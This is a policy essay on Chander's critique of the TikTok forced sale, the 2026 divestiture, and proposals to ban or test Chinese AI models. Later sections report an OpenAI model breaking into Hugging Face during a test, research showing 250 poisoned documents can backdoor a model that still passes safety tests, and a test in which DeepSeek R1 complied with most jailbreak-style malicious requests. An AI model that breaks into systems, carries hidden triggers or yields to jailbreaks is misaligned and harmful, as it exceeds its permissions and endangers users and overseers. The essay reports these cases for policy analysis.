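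Chander thought the judges had deferred far too much. On the panel he objected that they had dismissed legislators' repeatedly stated reasons as "stray comments" and had given too little weight to the safeguards TikTok negotiated with the government. He pointed out that Congress had not ordered the sale of Facebook after Russians covertly used it in 2016. He also doubted that a sale of TikTok could happen, because the American app was deeply entangled with the global one and China restricts the export of recommendation algorithms. Users might therefore be unable to carry on under a new owner, despite the court's assurance that they could.

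The best defense of the forced sale comes from Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor who debated Chander both on this panel and at Harvard. He concedes that there is no conclusive evidence of misuse but says China already has the means to use TikTok against the United States. If the two countries went to war over Taiwan, TikTok could fill with anti-American videos before the US government had time to react. He also distinguishes open propaganda from hidden control. Americans have a right to read Chinese propaganda, and Chinese officials could still post it under a new owner, but they could no longer secretly adjust what everyone else sees. In his view, the law both restricts and protects free expression, and a sale, unlike a ban, lets users keep their platform.

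Harvard University's *Did the TikTok ban go too far?* (2025) reports Chander's reply that this is "all speculative" and that First Amendment law does not usually tolerate restrictions on such grounds. Rozenshtein accepts that the harm has not happened. They disagree about how long a government must wait before acting, and more evidence about TikTok might not settle that. However, Rozenshtein's argument avoids Chander's best objection, because a data broker can sell China the locations of American phones but not control over what 170 million people watch.

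### The ground the Supreme Court chose

The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on January 17, 2025, a week after hearing arguments. The Court relied on the data claim alone. It did not decide whether the propaganda claim was a valid basis for the law, because it thought Congress would have passed the law for the data reason anyway. Since preventing data collection is unrelated to what anyone says on TikTok, the justices applied a middle level of scrutiny, which asks whether a law serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. They relied only on public evidence.

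The decision therefore rests on the claim that Chander had attacked most thoroughly. TikTok had made a version of his broker argument, saying that China has better ways to get such information. The Court answered that judges must give substantial deference to Congress's predictions, and that a government need not address every part of a problem at once. Because the Court deferred to Congress, its ruling leaves open Chander's policy argument that forcing a sale would do little for Americans' privacy. Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, said he did not know whether the law would work.

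Gorsuch also gave Chander some support on speech. He was glad that his colleagues had not endorsed the propaganda claim, because "one man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" Raw Story's *'Bungled' Supreme Court decision may have handed 'off limits' power to Trump* summarizes a later Guardian column in which the law professor Evelyn Douek and the free speech lawyer Jameel Jaffer went further, blaming the Court for failing to examine the security arguments carefully. The evidence was stronger than Chander allowed, but the Court deferred a great deal on whether China would actually use TikTok in this way.

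Chander had expected the defeat. On the December panel he agreed with Rozenshtein that the courts were unlikely to save TikTok.

### An unenforced ban and a disputed sale

Chander and Hans had also warned that TikTok could go dark on January 19, 2025. It did, but Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) noted that it was back before many users had missed it. The app stayed out of American app stores for 26 days, according to the law review article *TikTok on the Clock*. Trump had returned to office and now wanted to keep it running.

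The law allowed one 90-day extension, and only if a sale was already making progress, but Trump announced five. According to New York Times reporting quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Attorney General Pam Bondi told companies such as Apple and Google that they could lawfully keep serving TikTok, because the ban had to give way to the president's "core presidential national security and foreign affairs powers." Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, called this a radical theory under which a president could nullify Congress's foreign affairs powers. Brookings' *The TikTok ban that wasn't* described a de facto power to suspend laws.

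These events are awkward for "Trump v. TikTok." The courts had stopped Trump from banning the app without Congress in 2020, but in 2025 he set aside a ban that Congress had passed and the Supreme Court had upheld. At Harvard that February, Chander suggested that Trump could use IEEPA to keep TikTok running, since its users might otherwise move to RedNote, a Chinese app that stores its data in China. His worry was reasonable, as Americans were already joining RedNote. But he was proposing to get around an act of Congress with the same emergency law whose limits he had celebrated. Rozenshtein warned at the same event about presidents gaining the ability to rewrite laws.

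The sale closed in January 2026. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion by Justice Department lawyers, describes a joint venture with a majority of American investors. Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX together hold 45 percent, and ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent, just below the law's 20 percent threshold. The venture is retraining the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. The lawyers concluded from these facts in July 2026 that federal employees could again have TikTok on their work phones. Much of their information came from a letter by the venture's general counsel.

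Chander was therefore wrong that the law would probably become a lasting ban, although he may have been right that a clean separation was impractical. According to a later story carried by Hiru News, Reuters reported in September 2025, citing sources, that ByteDance would keep TikTok's American business operations and give up control of the data, content and algorithm. If ByteDance does still run part of the business, the sale seems not to have met the law's requirement to end every operational relationship. Rozenshtein had predicted in December 2024 that Trump might get ByteDance to "shuffle some papers around" and declare a divestiture.

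The choice of buyers has also revived Chander's old suspicion that politicians use security measures for other ends. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) accuses Trump of effectively giving his friends a controlling stake, and says the security concerns then disappeared. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, two shareholders in TikTok's competitors sued in March 2026, and a former ByteDance employee later joined them. They allege that Trump rejected a lawful bid worth $6 billion more because the bidders, unlike the winners, had not supported him financially. They also say ByteDance still owns the algorithm and receives aggregated data about American users.

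The government argues that the challengers sued too late and lack standing. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit left those objections to the panel that will hear the full case, which was still open in mid-November.

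## Restrictions on Chinese AI and Chander's alternatives to bans

In March 2024, while Congress was considering the TikTok bill, Chander, then a visiting scholar at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Axios that the United States might create "a precedent that comes back to haunt us" (Berkman Klein Center, 2024). The United States has since shut new Chinese drones out of its market, and in 2026 officials considered doing the same to Chinese AI models. Chander has said much less about drones, chips and AI models than about apps, so applying his TikTok arguments to them goes further than he has.

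On December 22, 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) blocked the sale of new foreign-made drones on security grounds. Scientific American's *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Made Drones, Citing National Security Risks* points out that farmers, engineers and disaster mappers, as well as hobbyists, depend on these drones. Miller (2026), writing in the Financial Times, called the decision a de facto ban on DJI, the Chinese company that leads the industry, and noted that it opens the market to American manufacturers. Because the FCC's list covered all foreign-made drones, fear of Beijing cannot be the whole explanation. The case fits well with Chander and Sun's point that digital sovereignty lends itself to protectionism.

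### Evidence, courts and rules for every company

On the December 2024 panel that Brennen and colleagues published, Chander said that the US and Chinese governments each try to break into the other's networks and that both spread covert propaganda. He cited a Reuters report on a Pentagon disinformation campaign about Chinese vaccines in the Philippines. But he called TikTok a "peculiar place" to look for the threat from China.

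Chander wants the government to show its evidence publicly before it bans anything. When President Biden revoked Trump's bans in 2021, he ordered a review of foreign adversaries' access to Americans' data and said the review should rest on "rigorous, evidence-based analysis." Chander and Sun take this to mean that Trump's orders had not met that standard.

A judge can ask whether a ban goes further than the danger requires. Judge Laurel Beeler did so in 2020 when she blocked the WeChat ban. She found, on a limited record, that the ban burdened substantially more speech than security required, especially because WeChat's users had no good substitute. The Supreme Court's later deference to Congress over TikTok showed that this kind of review restrains presidents more than legislators.

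Chander also suggested measures that would leave an app running. The government could address propaganda by requiring a label stating that an app's ultimate owner has its headquarters in Beijing. A label leaves people free to choose what they watch, but it would not show when Beijing was interfering with the feed. He wanted the government to address spying by securing American telephone networks, which the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon had penetrated. That would protect people whichever apps they used.

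On a Harvard panel that Chander moderated, Jenna Leventoff of the American Civil Liberties Union made a related proposal for a general privacy law, arguing that China could still get data from other sources if TikTok were banned (Hendrix and Iyer, 2024, *Transcript*). Such a law would apply to American and Chinese companies alike, and it would fit the principle in *The Electronic Silk Road* that imported services should obey local law. Under that principle, a government would set security conditions and admit any company that met them.

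### The agreement TikTok offered

TikTok offered to accept conditions of this kind. Under Project Texas, its proposed security agreement, American users' data and the recommendation algorithm would be stored on servers owned by Oracle, an American company. Oracle and others would inspect the algorithm, and engineers would build and deploy the American version of the app on Oracle's machines. A new company, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would control the data. Chander said three people would run it and the president could personally approve or reject them.

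TikTok apparently began carrying out the plan while still negotiating with the government. Agreements like this are the usual remedy when CFIUS finds a risk in a foreign investment, and scholars cited in *TikTok on the Clock* describe Congress's decision to force a sale as unusually aggressive.

The government refused the offer mainly because some data would still have gone to China and officials did not trust ByteDance to keep its promises. Chander replied that the two sides had negotiated each of the exceptions. If someone opened TikTok abroad, for example, the company had to send some information there to find out whether the person was American. It also needed to share data to catch cross-border fraud. He dismissed the alarm over leaked Social Security numbers, saying that they came from a business list of the app's top creators and that TikTok did not have ordinary users' numbers.

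The Berkman Klein Center's *TikTok offered an extraordinary deal. The U.S. government took a pass* (2024) quotes Chander as saying that the government "threw up its hands at the possibility of any kind of regulation." He later complained that neither the government nor the D.C. Circuit had said what would have been safe enough.

He is right that no American platform has accepted anything so intrusive. The agreement was also better suited to protecting data than to detecting propaganda. An auditor can check which machines hold a file and who has opened it. To detect propaganda, the auditor would have to recognize one politically motivated change among the many that engineers routinely make to a recommendation algorithm. Yet the Supreme Court upheld the forced sale on the data concerns alone, which the agreement did the most to address.

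The government's distrust is harder to dismiss, because an agreement with exceptions depends on the company using them honestly. But the eventual sale still required trust, because ByteDance kept a stake and Oracle, which would have guarded the data under the rejected plan, took a lead management role in the 2026 joint venture.

### How data policy affects AI development

Restrictions on data can also affect which countries build good AI. In his chapter of the Oxford volume, Woods finds that they could plausibly help or hinder the country that imposes them. Requiring companies to store data locally may give a country's researchers more material for training AI. Strict privacy rules may leave them with less, but could also keep foreign companies from exploiting the data and give the public time to trust the technology.

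Woods compares China, the EU and the United States. China has relatively few barriers to collecting data and a public that welcomes AI. In a 2020 Oxford survey, only 9 percent of Chinese respondents expected AI to be mostly harmful, compared with 43 percent of Europeans and 47 percent of North Americans. Europe's privacy rules make large data sets harder to assemble, so the EU plans shared pools of data for its researchers. The United States led the field without much data localization or a serious industrial policy, because its companies already had enormous data sets.

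Woods concludes that it is too early to tell whether strong digital sovereignty helps or hurts AI. He is more confident about how AI affects digital sovereignty. Governments that find AI useful, for instance to their armed forces, will probably want more control over data, which could in turn lead to more AI.

The American example shows that a country can lead in AI without forcing companies to keep data at home. Woods's four main variables are training data, industrial policy, national laws and norms, and public attitudes. He does not claim the list is complete, and it omits advanced chips, which the United States has tried hard to keep from China. He also mostly considers AI developed within a country's borders. But anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so it can cross borders as a file. A government that wants to keep such a model out has to control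 what its own companies and citizens do with that file.

### Using DeepSeek's app or running its model

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model became famous in January 2025, offers an app and downloadable models. The app raises the same worry as TikTok. According to GZERO Media, its privacy policy indicates that it can send users' data to China Mobile, a state-owned company under US sanctions. Italy banned DeepSeek on privacy grounds, and Australia and Taiwan blocked it on government devices.

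Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute and a former State Department adviser, argues in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) that Chinese AI will pose greater risks than TikTok. He points out that people give these systems business plans and unpublished code. Some American developers also connect their products to DeepSeek's servers in China. Each request can carry up to 100,000 words, and those products' customers may not know where the text goes.

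The dangerous waters theory is more persuasive for Chinese AI than it was for TikTok. Chander's best reply in the TikTok case was his argument about data brokers, but brokers do not ordinarily sell a company's unpublished code.

A company can avoid this risk by downloading the model and running it on its own computers, where its conversations can stay. An American cloud provider can also host the model without sending anything to China. But defects in the model remain in either case. In KrASIA's *Is DeepSeek next in line for a TikTok-like US ban?*, the computer scientist Jason Corso likewise separates two layers of risk.

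One possible defect is a backdoor, a hidden weakness that makes a model misbehave when it receives a particular input. Fedasiuk cites research by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters. A model with a backdoor can pass the usual safety tests. Another possible defect is political bias, since Beijing requires Chinese models to censor answers that it thinks threaten social stability.

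These defects differ from the hidden control over TikTok's feed that worried Rozenshtein, because a downloaded model stays the same until its user changes it. A saboteur would have to plant a backdoor before the download and then find a way to trigger it. That risk is a reason to test models carefully, especially in sensitive systems, but a weak reason to treat every downloaded copy as if Beijing were operating it.

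### Should the US ban Chinese models or test them?

The debate became urgent on July 16, 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less than comparable American models. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban advanced Chinese models. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* described options including putting Chinese laboratories on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, and making American companies that host the models meet security requirements and accept liability.

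Some members of Congress also wanted restrictions. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed barring imports of all Chinese AI technology. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton published a letter requesting a narrower measure, a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models. No blanket ban was in force as of July 28, 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026).

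Informal warnings would avoid the checks Chander relies on. If a company drops a Chinese model because an official informally warned it, the company has no order to challenge in court, and the official does not have to publish evidence. A formal ban under IEEPA, which officials also discussed, would be easier to challenge. A judge might have to decide whether model weights count as "informational materials," the exemption that helped defeat the TikTok ban in 2020.

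Mark MacCarthy, a technology policy scholar, proposes another approach in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (Just Security, 2026). He would require every highly capable model, American or Chinese, to pass tests before release and to keep passing them afterward. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. A model that failed could not be sold in the United States. MacCarthy would eventually like a neutral international agency to do the testing. China already screens models before their public release, though it does so to control their content.

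Recent accidents support his view that the danger does not depend on nationality. During a test, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face tried to use a closed American model to help analyze the attack, but the model's safeguards classified the request as hacking and blocked it. The company then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. A ban on Chinese models could have prevented the company from using the model that worked.

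Fedasiuk also rejects an outright ban. Copies of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models are available from dozens of sites, and a ban might cover thousands of versions adapted by developers with no link to Chinese intelligence. He proposes that AI services disclose where they process data, and that federal contractors stop using models that process it in adversary countries. Models on American cloud services would have to meet minimum safety standards. Fedasiuk admits that disclosure will not help customers who care only about price.

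Fedasiuk's case for safety standards rests partly on a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests that used common tricks to get around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for similar American models. TechRepublic cautions that the results apply only to the DeepSeek versions tested. Fedasiuk expects his standards to exclude many Chinese models in practice. They would still be fairer than a ban by nationality, provided they also excluded American models with the same score.

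MacCarthy and Fedasiuk disagree mainly about whether a model's origin matters once it has passed a test. MacCarthy thinks any safety regime good enough for American models should be good enough for Chinese ones. Fedasiuk worries that Chinese law obliges developers to help the security services and that a test might miss a backdoor. His caution seems right for a power grid or a weapons system, where a single undetected backdoor could do great harm. For most other uses, testing plus a rule about where the data goes would deal with the main risks and come closer to Chander's idea of admitting foreign services under local law. Neither plan could recall a flawed model that people had already downloaded.

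American officials also accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This complaint has little to do with users' safety. An earlier Just Security article describes disclosures, up to February 2026, of industrial-scale distillation. In July, officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Moonshot denied it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 was unlikely to have had much effect, given the dates.

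Even a well-founded accusation would not show that Kimi K3 endangers its users. MacCarthy argues that a company should take complaints about stolen intellectual property to the International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports after hearing a case. The hearing would also subject the evidence to the kind of scrutiny Chander wanted for TikTok. The Atlantic Council likewise calls a categorical ban on Chinese open models short-sighted.

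### Are AI markets dividing?

Chander's 2021 column warned of "technology cold wars," in which rival states shut out each other's companies. The market for advanced chips is close to such a conflict. The United States has allowed Nvidia to ship limited quantities of its H200 chips to China, but *Export Controls*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the company expects no meaningful shipments soon because both governments restrict them. CSIS also finds that American controls pushed China to speed up its own chip production. The United States has sometimes used the controls to raise revenue or bargain over trade, which supports Chander's suspicion that security measures serve other ends.

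American restrictions on chips have so far not produced two separate markets for AI models. Fedasiuk puts the Chinese share of global AI workloads at 1 percent in late 2024 and 30 percent a year later. On OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. The OpenRouter figure probably overstates China's share of the whole market, because the platform's customers can switch models easily and often look for low prices.

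The states of Virginia, Texas and New York have restricted Chinese AI. In June 2026 the federal government also acted against foreign access to two American models, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. Fortune (2026) called the measure a ban and suggested that it might vindicate China's drive for technological self-sufficiency.

American restrictions only partly caused that drive. China had its own reasons, and its firewall and content rules kept out American services long before the chip controls. Low prices explain much of the demand for Chinese models, especially in developing countries, but the June ban gave foreign customers another reason to choose them. A business that has downloaded Qwen can keep running it even if Washington changes the rules and cuts off access to models on Anthropic's servers.
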